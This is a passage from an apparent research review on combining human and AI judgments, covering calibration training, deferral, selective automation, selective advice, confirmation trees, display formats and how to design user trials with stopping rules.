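The table compares calibration feedback with the display from the 2023 experiment.

| | Calibration feedback | Side-by-side display |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Practice cases with known answers, and users' confidence in each answer | 20 unaided answers from each user, and thousands of solved cases with a few clear attributes |
| Time before starting | 20 practice cases in the 2024 experiments | 20 cases plus rule editing |
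| Time on each case | Forming a first answer and judging one's confidence | Reading and comparing two gauges |
| Who estimates the user's accuracy | The user | The system |
| Main test with AI | 57 trained people, compared with 60 untrained | 59 people with both gauges, compared with 59 who saw only AI confidence |

Feedback needs much less data, and it can work for X-rays or written reports, which the rules in the 2023 system couldn't handle. But someone still has to supply the right answers. A hospital can take them from old cases with confirmed diagnoses. A company predicting whether new hires will do well may wait years for the answers, and by then the job may have changed.

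Twenty practice cases are also too few for precise feedback. If a user gives four answers at 85% confidence and is perfectly calibrated at that level, there is an 11% chance that the chart will show them right half the time or less. They might then lower their confidence for no good reason. As with competence estimates, the designer can adjust noisy figures toward the group's average, or combine neighboring confidence levels until each has enough answers.

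Ma and colleagues prefer training partly because it preserves autonomy. They point out that the 2023 interfaces nudged people toward one answer. However, people in the 2023 experiment didn't rate their autonomy significantly lower with the side-by-side display, and telling someone that they tend to be overconfident also influences them. The clearer difference is that an employer can delete practice results once training ends, while a display requires a current estimate of each user's accuracy for as long as they use it.

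Nobody in these experiments returned days or weeks later, so it isn't clear how long the benefits of training last. They might fade quickly for people who work with a confident AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's self-confidence drifted toward the AI's over 40 cases. A display doesn't depend on users remembering their training, but its estimates also go out of date as users' accuracy changes. Training is the better option if it also improves people's skill at the task itself, because they keep that skill when the AI is unavailable.

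The 2024 paper argues for training over the 2023 side-by-side display, but none of these experiments compared the two. Comparing results across the two papers would favor training unfairly, because the trained group learned the right answers to 20 practice cases and the 2023 participants did not. In a fair experiment, everyone would do the same practice cases and see the right answers. One group would then get feedback on its confidence, another would get the display, and a third would get neither.

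Until someone runs that experiment, training is probably the better first choice for a stable group of users with plenty of solved cases to practice on. It can improve their own answers even if it does little for their use of the AI, and it doesn't require a model of each person. Practice also produces the answers and confidence ratings needed to recalibrate users' self-confidence, so a designer can add an estimate of their likely correctness later if they still misjudge which cases to leave to the AI.

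## Letting the system act on the comparison without showing it

Training leaves the comparison to the user. A system can instead make the comparison itself and act on it without showing either figure, as one did for two groups in the 2023 experiment. For those groups, the comparison affected only when or whether users saw the AI's answer. Other systems decide who answers, or combine several answers into one. By the earlier rough estimate, automatically choosing between the user's answer and the AI's would have beaten people who saw both figures by about three points.

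### Passing cases to the person

Learning to defer applies the comparison directly by giving the person the cases they are more likely than the model to get right. Online platforms do something similar when a model removes obviously prohibited posts and leaves ambiguous ones to human moderators, who understand the cultural context better.

According to Ramgolam and colleagues, early systems estimated the AI's confidence and the expert's separately, then compared them. Later systems trained the AI and the rule for deferring to the expert together, so that the AI could specialize in cases the expert finds hard.

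Deferral avoids one problem with the side-by-side display, because a person who receives a case without the AI's answer is unaided, as the competence estimate assumes. But the system can't account for what only the person knows. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of a certain kind of loan application. On 30% of them, the loan officer knows something useful about the applicant's employer and is right 95% of the time. On the rest, the officer is right 60% of the time. The officer's average is 70.5%, so the system always uses the AI's answer and is right on 75%. If it used the officer's answer only where the officer has the extra knowledge, it would be right on 81%.

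A display would show the officer about 70% for themselves and 75% for the AI, and they could overrule the AI whenever they knew more. They would still do better than the automatic system if they also kept their own answer in some of the cases where they knew nothing extra, as long as these were fewer than about 57% of such cases. The freedom to choose is therefore valuable here even if the officer uses it quite badly.

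Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a deferral system falls short of the best possible choice if the person's private information ever changes whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. The more fine-grained the person's expertise is, the more detailed the system's model of it has to be, and a system that captured all of that expertise would have little need for the person.

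Combining the person's answer with the AI's makes it easier to use information that only the person has, because their answer already reflects it. But a combination can double-count information that both have. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested the confusion-matrix method described earlier, using photographs that both people and the AI saw, the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combined predictions.

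Deferral can also make a bad estimate permanent. If the system underrates a user on one kind of case, it stops sending them those cases and never collects the answers that would correct the estimate. A designer can prevent this by sending users a small random share of the cases that the AI would normally handle.

### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

A simpler policy automates every case where the AI is confident enough and leaves the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability for each.

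In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each statement was true. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI. The researchers therefore designed a policy that automates those cases and compared it with four alternatives in a second stage, where new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

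| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7% |
| People | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three AI probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| People | No AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with having people judge every statement with the AI's probability shown, and it cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. On the cases left to people, showing them the AI's probability made almost no difference.

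This policy used the average person's accuracy at each level of AI confidence rather than estimating each user's competence. The researchers calculated that tailoring it to individuals, for example using their accuracy on early statements, would not improve it much. A designer may therefore get most of the benefit of acting on the comparison without modeling individual users.

People did worse than they could have because they gave the AI's probability too little influence on their final judgment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own evidence was from the group that didn't see AI probabilities, then calculated how much weight people gave that evidence when they also saw the AI's figure. In a simple version of their model, the correct weight for each source is 1. Participants gave the AI 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. A weight of 1.6 is like treating evidence that justifies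 70% confidence as if it justified almost 80%. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the reverse among radiologists, who gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI only 0.26. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, a competence estimate should help amateurs more, and professionals may have a greater need for evidence that the AI's figure is sound. The fact-checking experiment did not test a competence estimate, so it can't show how much of the 1.7 points a side-by-side display would recover.

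Involving people improves accuracy less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its probability every time and made the final decision, they would be right on only 83.0%. Selective automation would still send them 13.9% of the statements, but its accuracy would be 86.7%, barely higher than the model's.

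Automation would also have improved scores on one task in a smaller study, the visual-puzzle research by Cohen and colleagues. Twenty people saw the AI's probability for every possible answer and got 60.5% right, the highest score of any display tested, though not significantly higher than the others. The researchers recalculated the results using the AI's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than a set margin, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 69.5%. The recalculation reused the same people's answers to ten puzzles, so it is a benchmark and not a separate trial.

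The same rule might have failed in their study of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and automation would have made those mistakes final. People who read the AI's written explanations got 72.5% right, while the AI alone got only 60%, so automating its answers would have lost the improvement that people contributed.

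For an automatic rule to help, people must also be able to do better than the AI on some cases, and the rule must be able to identify those cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI did far better than the human raters, and the best rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The study was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

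### Choosing when to advise

Users can keep the final decision while the system chooses which cases to advise them on. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person gave a first estimate for 50 defendants. For one group, a policy then determined whether to show an algorithm's estimate. The policy had been trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's. Unlike the 2023 system, it could use the person's first answer.

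The policy chose correctly whether to advise 74.1% of the time, and advised in 37% of cases. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, users adopted its exact value 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% in a group that always saw the algorithm's estimate. Better timing explains little of this gap, because people who received advice at random moments still adopted it 68.3% of the time. Noti and Chen suggest that people pay more attention to advice when it is rare.

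Selective advice improved predictions slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and the penalty is the squared error, the group with selective advice scored 0.781, the group that always saw advice 0.770, and the group with random timing 0.755. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78. People with selective advice were therefore more accurate than the other two groups, but no better than a constant guess on this measure. A group that saw the algorithm's estimate only when it actually was closer to the truth scored 0.825, above the algorithm's own 0.80.

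Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, the group with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, while the group that always saw advice missed 42%. But the group with selective advice wrongly labeled fewer of the other defendants as high risk (23% versus 38%).

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar drawback among clinicians. Withholding doubtful AI predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians learned that the AI was abstaining, they made significantly more false-negative errors, more often failing to select something that applied. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. Designers should therefore count false negatives and false positives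 separately, especially where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

A system can also adapt its advice to how an individual responds to it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose an adviser that learns where an expert makes mistakes and when that expert accepts contradictory advice. It gives no advice when the expected improvement doesn't justify the time the expert would spend considering it.

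Suppose the AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with a user on yes-or-no questions. Each time the user switches, the expected gain is 0.4 right answers (0.7 − 0.3). If the user accepts 70% of contradictory advice, whether it is right or wrong, the system must interrupt them about 3.6 times for each extra right answer. If they accept only 20%, it takes 12.5 interruptions on average. The same advice could therefore be worth giving to the first user but not the second.

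Wolczynski and colleagues report that their adviser added more value than standard advisers and did not make experts' decisions worse. But they combined real data with simulated behavior, and actual experts might change their habits once they noticed which advice they were getting.

### Independent answers with a tie-breaker

Another option, the hybrid confirmation tree, needs neither a competence estimate nor AI confidence. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection.

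The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer after the first person and the AI disagreed.

| In disagreements | Share of all cases | Person who saw the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

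People who saw advice usually kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The tie-breaker had no first answer to keep. The tree does worse when the AI is wrong but better overall, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

The tree also uses more human labor, since it needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage over a single advised person may come from the second opinion rather than from keeping the answers independent. Nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie, and knowing might make people more careful or more cautious.

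The tree beats the AI alone only if the people are accurate enough. It overrules the AI only when two people independently agree against it. If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, both people are right and the AI wrong in 7.2% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2), while both are wrong and the AI right in 12.8% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The tree is then right 74.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If each person is right 70% of the time, overruling the AI corrects it in 9.8% of cases and introduces an error in 7.2%, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time.

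Competence estimates could help identify good tie-breakers. Berger and colleagues found that people did better in the tree than with AI advice if the tie-breaker had average or high ability, but worse if the tie-breaker was weak. An estimate of overall ability would be enough to choose tie-breakers, and an organization could reserve its best experts for disagreements.

### Open and hidden steering

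Automation takes some decisions away from the user, and a selective adviser withholds some information. In the fact-checking experiment, keeping people in charge of every decision lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, and the calculated loss for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may still prefer people to make the final decision. In that case, the best policy they found was to show the AI's probability on every case.

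A different objection to silently changing what users see is that it influences them without giving them a chance to disagree. Someone who doesn't know that the system withheld an AI answer can't ask to see it. A side-by-side display also steers people by showing whose answer is more likely to be right, but they can see this influence and reject it, as the quarter of participants who ignored the figures in 2023 did.

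But showing the figures protects users only if they can tell when the figures are wrong. In the photograph experiment described earlier, most participants thought miscalibrated AI confidence was appropriate. A visible figure that nobody can check may influence people as effectively as a hidden rule, and can also make them feel the decision was entirely their own.

A system can also tell people that it is acting on the comparison. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested different messages on a wildlife conservation task. Telling people that the system had deferred to them, without revealing the AI's prediction, made them significantly more accurate. The designer can therefore explain the rule before people start and tell them when it applies, but such a message needs testing, given the clinicians' extra false negatives.

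The steering is harder to defend if the system changes the information itself. Agarwal and colleagues consider exaggerating the AI's probability to make up for people's weak response to it, but warn that this may stop working once people notice. The adviser designed by Wolczynski and colleagues favors advice that is likely both to be right and to convince the expert. Noti and Chen set a clearer limit by keeping their risk algorithm separate from the policy that decides when to advise, so the policy can hide an estimate but cannot distort it.

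Hidden steering also makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose an AI flags a tumor, the system withholds the warning because it estimates that the doctor is more likely to be right, and the doctor misses the tumor. It would be unfair to blame only the doctor, who made the final decision without a warning that the hospital's own system had produced. The hospital should record what the system withheld and why, and make someone answerable for the rule that decides when to withhold warnings. Responsibility is simpler to assign under full automation, because the organization that chose the threshold clearly made the decision.

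The confirmation tree avoids some of these problems. Every final answer to a yes-or-no question is one that at least one person chose independently, and people keep practicing without AI help. But a colleague can overrule the first person, and the two may disagree about who is responsible for the decision.

### When to act and when to show

Automation suits large numbers of similar cases where users rarely have information the system lacks and someone can correct mistakes afterward. The designer can use an organization's records to find the confidence level above which the AI is more accurate than people's final decisions. Automating the cases above that level should raise accuracy if the AI's confidence is reliable there. The cutoffs of 33% and 69% in the fact-checking experiment apply only to that task and model.

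A display is better where users often have private knowledge, or where the law or professional duty requires them to make the decision. It also suits people who are still learning the job, because they see every case. Selective advice fits the same settings if users already give a first answer and have little time. The tree makes sense when errors are serious enough to justify a second opinion, and when two people who agree with each other but not with the AI are usually right.

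Automatic deferral and a side-by-side display don't combine well. If the system gives users only the cases where they are more likely than the AI to be right, the display will favor them every time, and they will learn nothing from the comparison that they couldn't infer from receiving the case.

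## Choosing the form of the display and testing it with users

A designer who shows the comparison has to choose when to show it, how to express it, which cases to show it on and how much to explain. No published experiment appears to have compared these options for a competence estimate, so most of the evidence comes from studies of AI advice and AI confidence.

### Before or after the first answer

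Showing everything at once saves time, while asking for a first answer keeps the user's judgment independent but may make it harder to change.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared showing an AI's answer before and after people gave their own. In the study, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. People were right about 92% of the time when they saw the AI's answer from the start, and 93% of the time when they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The difference was not statistically significant.

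The order did change which mistakes people made. Those who answered first did better on pairs the AI got right and worse on pairs it got wrong, the reverse of what earlier research suggests. However, the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so a different nine could have given another result.

For a competence estimate, the answer-first version seems the better default, with the comparison shown only if the user and the AI disagree. When they agree, the comparison can't change whose answer to use, so leaving it out loses little and spares users from reading two gauges on most cases. Showing everything at once makes more sense when users have only seconds per case.

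### Percentages, ranges or a verdict

People don't necessarily act on a percentage, even an accurate one. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had 50 people judge 15 skin lesions, see an AI's answer and then answer again. Some saw no AI confidence, some a raw percentage and some a calibrated one. People in these groups did not switch answers more often when the AI was more confident. Only the group that saw frequencies did. For example, they might be told that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

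This is weak support for frequencies, because each format had only about a dozen users. The wording may also have exaggerated the AI's doubt, because its second number falls with the square of the AI's confidence, from about 90 when confidence is 95% to about 52 when it is 72%. When users had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, they still switched to it 44–61% of the time, with no significant difference between formats.

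A careful label is unlikely to fix a misleading number. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), researchers showed users the same score for an AI's explanation under different names, in some cases a generic "AI confidence". Users' accuracy and over-reliance hardly changed. A designer who is unsure of a competence estimate should therefore change what the display shows instead of labelling it "approximate".

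Suppose a user has judged 22 similar cases and got 15 right. The user's gauge shows 68%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the AI's shows 72%. If the user had got 16 right, the user's gauge would show 73%, higher than the AI's. Even if the AI's figure is exact, and the designer has no other information about the user, the chance that the AI is the better source is only about 66%. The display would therefore favor the wrong source about one time in three, and a user who sees only the two percentages can't tell this.

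The table compares this near-tie with a clear gap, where the user got 12 of 22 similar cases right and the AI's confidence is 80%. About 80% of the ranges should contain the user's true chance of being right.

| Format | Near-tie | Clear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two percentages | You 68%, AI 72% | You 55%, AI 80% |
| Range for the user | You 55–81%, AI 72% | You 41–68%, AI 80% |
| Verdict only | Too close to call | The AI is more likely to be right |

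The range shows the near-tie because the AI's figure falls well inside it. In the second case the AI's figure lies outside the range, so the user has good reason to defer to the AI. A verdict is the easiest format to read, but it hides the size of the gap, which users need to weigh their own knowledge of the case against the figures.

In a small study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users were less confident in their decisions with a design that displayed uncertainty than with one that did not. Lower confidence may be appropriate in a near-tie, but designers should still check whether wide ranges make users hesitate on cases they usually get right.

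### When to say nothing

If the estimate of the user's likely correctness has a standard error of 10 points, it must differ from the AI's confidence by about 13 points (1.28 × 10) before the designer can be 90% sure which source is better. If the AI's figure also has an independent standard error of 5 points, the required difference is about 14 points.

But withholding a verdict below that threshold can lead users to make more mistakes. When the user's estimate is 68% and the AI's is 72%, deferring to the AI still gives an average of four more right answers per hundred cases. Just below the threshold, a user who always keeps their own answer would get almost 13 fewer right per hundred than by deferring. A reasonable compromise is to show "too close to call" when the gap is under 5 points, the range without a verdict from 5 to 13 points, and the range with a verdict above that. The designer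 should recalculate these cutoffs as the estimate becomes more precise.

Occasionally withholding advice may also keep people listening. Mayer, in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, notes that people routinely switch off AI advice they didn't ask for. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that sometimes gave no advice. Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. For roughly half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

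On those last two decisions, participants who rated their own financial skill highly accepted 53% of the advice if the AI had sometimes been silent and 38% if it had always advised. The other participants accepted 68% with the selective AI and 73% with the constant one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that confident users tire of weighing advice against their own judgment.

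The selective AI's silence may not explain the whole difference. When it said nothing, the constant AI recommended one good option that was no better than the other, so it told some participants to replace one good choice with another. That could have irritated confident users in particular. The study also withheld the advice itself, whereas a side-by-side display would withhold only the comparison.

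Letting users open the comparison when they want it is less promising. In two other experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people comparing pairs of faces could ask for the AI's answer or for a similarity score. They asked for the answer on 27% of pairs and tended to follow it. They asked for the score on 13%, and then followed the AI less than usual and made more mistakes. The researchers think people wanted the answer when they were undecided and the score when they already doubted the AI. If users treat a competence estimate like the score, they will open it mainly when they already doubt the AI.

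### How much to explain

The screen should include a short note on where the estimate comes from, such as "15 of 22 similar cases right". For an estimate from a simulated user, the note could read "predicted from 20 of your earlier answers".

Longer explanations can go in the training. The puzzle solvers studied by Cohen and colleagues became more confident but not more accurate after reading explanations, and explaining how the system models the user could have the same effect. The designer can test this by asking users, after practice, what the figure means and when to ignore it.

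### The groups in a trial

A trial should use past cases with known answers, so that no patient or applicant suffers from a bad decision. Every participant gives a first answer and a confidence rating, then sees the AI's answer and confidence, and then gives a final answer. The groups differ only in the estimate they see of their own likely correctness. One group sees no estimate, one sees real estimates, and one sees uninformative estimates.

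The best way to make the estimates uninformative is to shuffle each person's own figures between cases. Their average and spread stay the same, so the display is no more flattering or discouraging overall, but it no longer indicates which cases the person will get right. Another person's estimates for the same cases would work less well, because they would still indicate which cases are hard. They could instead be shown to a further group to test whether the estimate has to be personal.

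The benchmark of always following the higher figure doesn't need its own participants, because researchers can calculate its score from the recorded first answers, the AI's answers and the real estimates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical framework for a related comparison between people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

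| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Real estimates minus AI confidence alone | The whole effect of adding the second gauge |
| Shuffled estimates minus AI confidence alone | The effect of having a second gauge that doesn't distinguish cases |
| Real estimates minus shuffled estimates | The value of matching the estimate to the case |
| Benchmark minus real estimates | What people lose by choosing for themselves, or gain if the result is negative |

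The shuffled group matters because even a meaningless figure can change behavior. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied on an AI more when they saw any accuracy figure for it, even 50% on a question with two answers. Showing users an estimate of their own likely correctness might increase self-reliance in the same way.

Shuffling also means giving people false information about themselves, so the trial needs approval from an ethics board. Researchers can state in the consent form that some participants will see figures that don't reflect their ability, without revealing which ones. This may make everyone trust the gauges a little less, but it affects all the groups equally. Employers should never receive the figures. Participants should be able to stop at any time. Before anyone in the shuffled group leaves, researchers should explain that the person's figures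 were meaningless, show them their real results and let them withdraw their data. Any follow-up weeks later then measures the group after this correction, a limitation worth accepting.

### Why agreement with the AI misleads

The main outcome should be accuracy on cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. The researchers should also report how often users switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

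A simple measure of agreement includes people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. In the face-matching experiment, people who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI on about 38% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28% for those who saw its answer from the start. By that measure, answering first increased over-reliance. But on about 26% of all the pairs the AI got wrong, the first answer already matched the AI's mistake. Kokje and colleagues excluded these cases and concluded that answering first reduced over-reliance. The same correction is impossible for the group that saw the AI's answer from the start, because it gave no first answers, so the trial has to collect first answers in every group.

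Users can also become more accurate without getting better at judging the AI's advice. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) shows that people who can't tell good advice from bad still become more accurate by accepting more of it, provided the AI is good enough. To separate better judgment from greater agreement, researchers can use two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion measures their general leaning toward one response. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applied both measures to people judging texts with and without AI help.

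Sensitivity for switching is Z(switching rate when the AI is right) − Z(switching rate when the AI is wrong), where Z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table shows three invented displays, which all assume an AI that is right in 70% of its disagreements with users.

| | Switching when AI right | Switching when AI wrong | Sensitivity | Accuracy after disagreement |
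|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Display B | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Display C | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 75% |

Display B beats display A only because people switch more. Someone who switched every time would score 70%, and only display C improves people's choices enough to beat that. The face-matching experiment is a real example in which people did modestly better than always switching. People who answered first switched in 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. This made them right in 68% of disagreements, compared with 64% if they had always switched.

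Ma and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures based on behavior, such as whether people rely on the AI more when it is more confident, from measures based on outcomes. A trial that reports only how often users followed the higher of the two figures would show that they read the display, but not that it helped them.

### How many people and how many cases

The gain in the 2023 experiment was about 0.43 standard deviations of participants' scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual 5% level, a trial needs this many people per group:

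2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.43² ≈ 85

A sensible target is 85 to 90 people per group, which allows for rounding and a slightly less efficient statistical test. With 59 per group, the 2023 experiment had only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. These numbers include only people who finish and pass the checks. Wolczynski and colleagues excluded almost a quarter of the 600 people they recruited, and a trial with similar losses would need to recruit about 115 per group.

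Even that may be too few for the most important comparison, between real and shuffled estimates. If half the gain comes simply from having a second gauge, the difference between the two is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many people, about 340 per group.

Giving each person more cases can help as much as adding people. Much of the spread in scores on 20 cases is luck, and doubling the number of cases reduces that spread. If the spread were entirely luck, giving each person 40 cases would halve the number of people needed.

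More varied cases also make the result apply more widely. Suppose a display's benefit averages 4 points but varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15. If everyone in a trial sees the same 20 cases, the choice of cases alone gives a standard error of 3.4 points (15 / √20), however many people take part. With 200 cases, this falls to 1.1 points. Real cases vary widely. In the skin-lesion study, first answers were right 6% to 90% of the time, depending on the lesion. In one of the face-matching experiments, the estimated variance between face pairs was almost three times that between people.

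A good plan is to draw 40 cases at random for each participant from a pool of several hundred, and to use a statistical model that accounts for differences among people and among cases. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the 40 and people are right on about half of those, each person provides about five cases where their own answer is right and the AI's is wrong. Ninety people provide 450 such cases, enough to measure the difference between groups in how often people switch to a wrong answer to within about 7 percentage points at best. Adding AI mistakes to the pool would provide more of these cases, but the AI's displayed confidence would no longer match its accuracy.

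### Effects that take time

A single session can't show what happens after months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they keep using an algorithm. The paper distinguishes three effects. The immediate effect is what happens the first time someone gets help. The habituation effect compares decisions by people who have had help all along with those of people getting it for the first time at the same point. The skilling effect compares unaided decisions by people who have just lost the help with those of people who never had it.

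A gauge of the user's own likely correctness might help at first until users stop noticing it, or it might confuse them at first and help once they have learned to read it. An average over the whole trial would hide both patterns.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all three by randomly assigning people to one of four groups, which have the help throughout, never have it, start it at different times, or stop it at different times. They warn against switching help on and off at random from case to case, because what people learn on one case affects the next. With a competence estimate, someone who saw several low estimates in a row might still doubt themselves on cases where none is shown.

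A short trial can include a simpler version, in which everyone finishes with 20 cases without the AI's help. The trial also needs a group that never sees the AI, because a loss of skill common to all the displays would otherwise go unnoticed. Participants should also rate their confidence on the last 20 cases, to show whether the second gauge prevents the lasting drift toward the AI's confidence seen in *As Confidence Aligns*.

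### Results that should stop a deployment

The designer should write down the stopping rules before seeing any results. Any of these findings should be enough to keep the display out of use, at least until someone fixes the cause:

- On held-out cases, comparing the estimate with AI confidence picks the right source no more often than using one average figure for everyone. In that case the trial shouldn't start.
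- The estimate is off by ten points or more at some level of AI confidence where that error would change which source looks better.
- Real estimates work no better than shuffled ones. The designer should choose the smallest worthwhile gain in advance, perhaps two points, and stop if the whole 95% interval lies below it. An interval from −1 to 6 points calls for a larger trial.
- People switch to wrong answers more often than with AI confidence alone, and the extra right answers don't make up for the harm. In screening for a serious disease, one missed case may outweigh several false alarms.
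- People with the display are less accurate than the AI alone, and there is no legal, ethical or practical reason for a person to decide.
- Unaided accuracy at the end is lower than among people who never saw the AI, or self-confidence has become a worse guide to accuracy.
- An identifiable group, such as new staff or people who see mostly low figures, does worse than with AI confidence alone, even if the average improves.

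After launch, the designer can keep hiding the estimate of users' own likely correctness from a small random group, compare that group with the users who see it, and apply the same limits as in the trial. The AI and its users will change, so a display that passed its trial may fail a year later.
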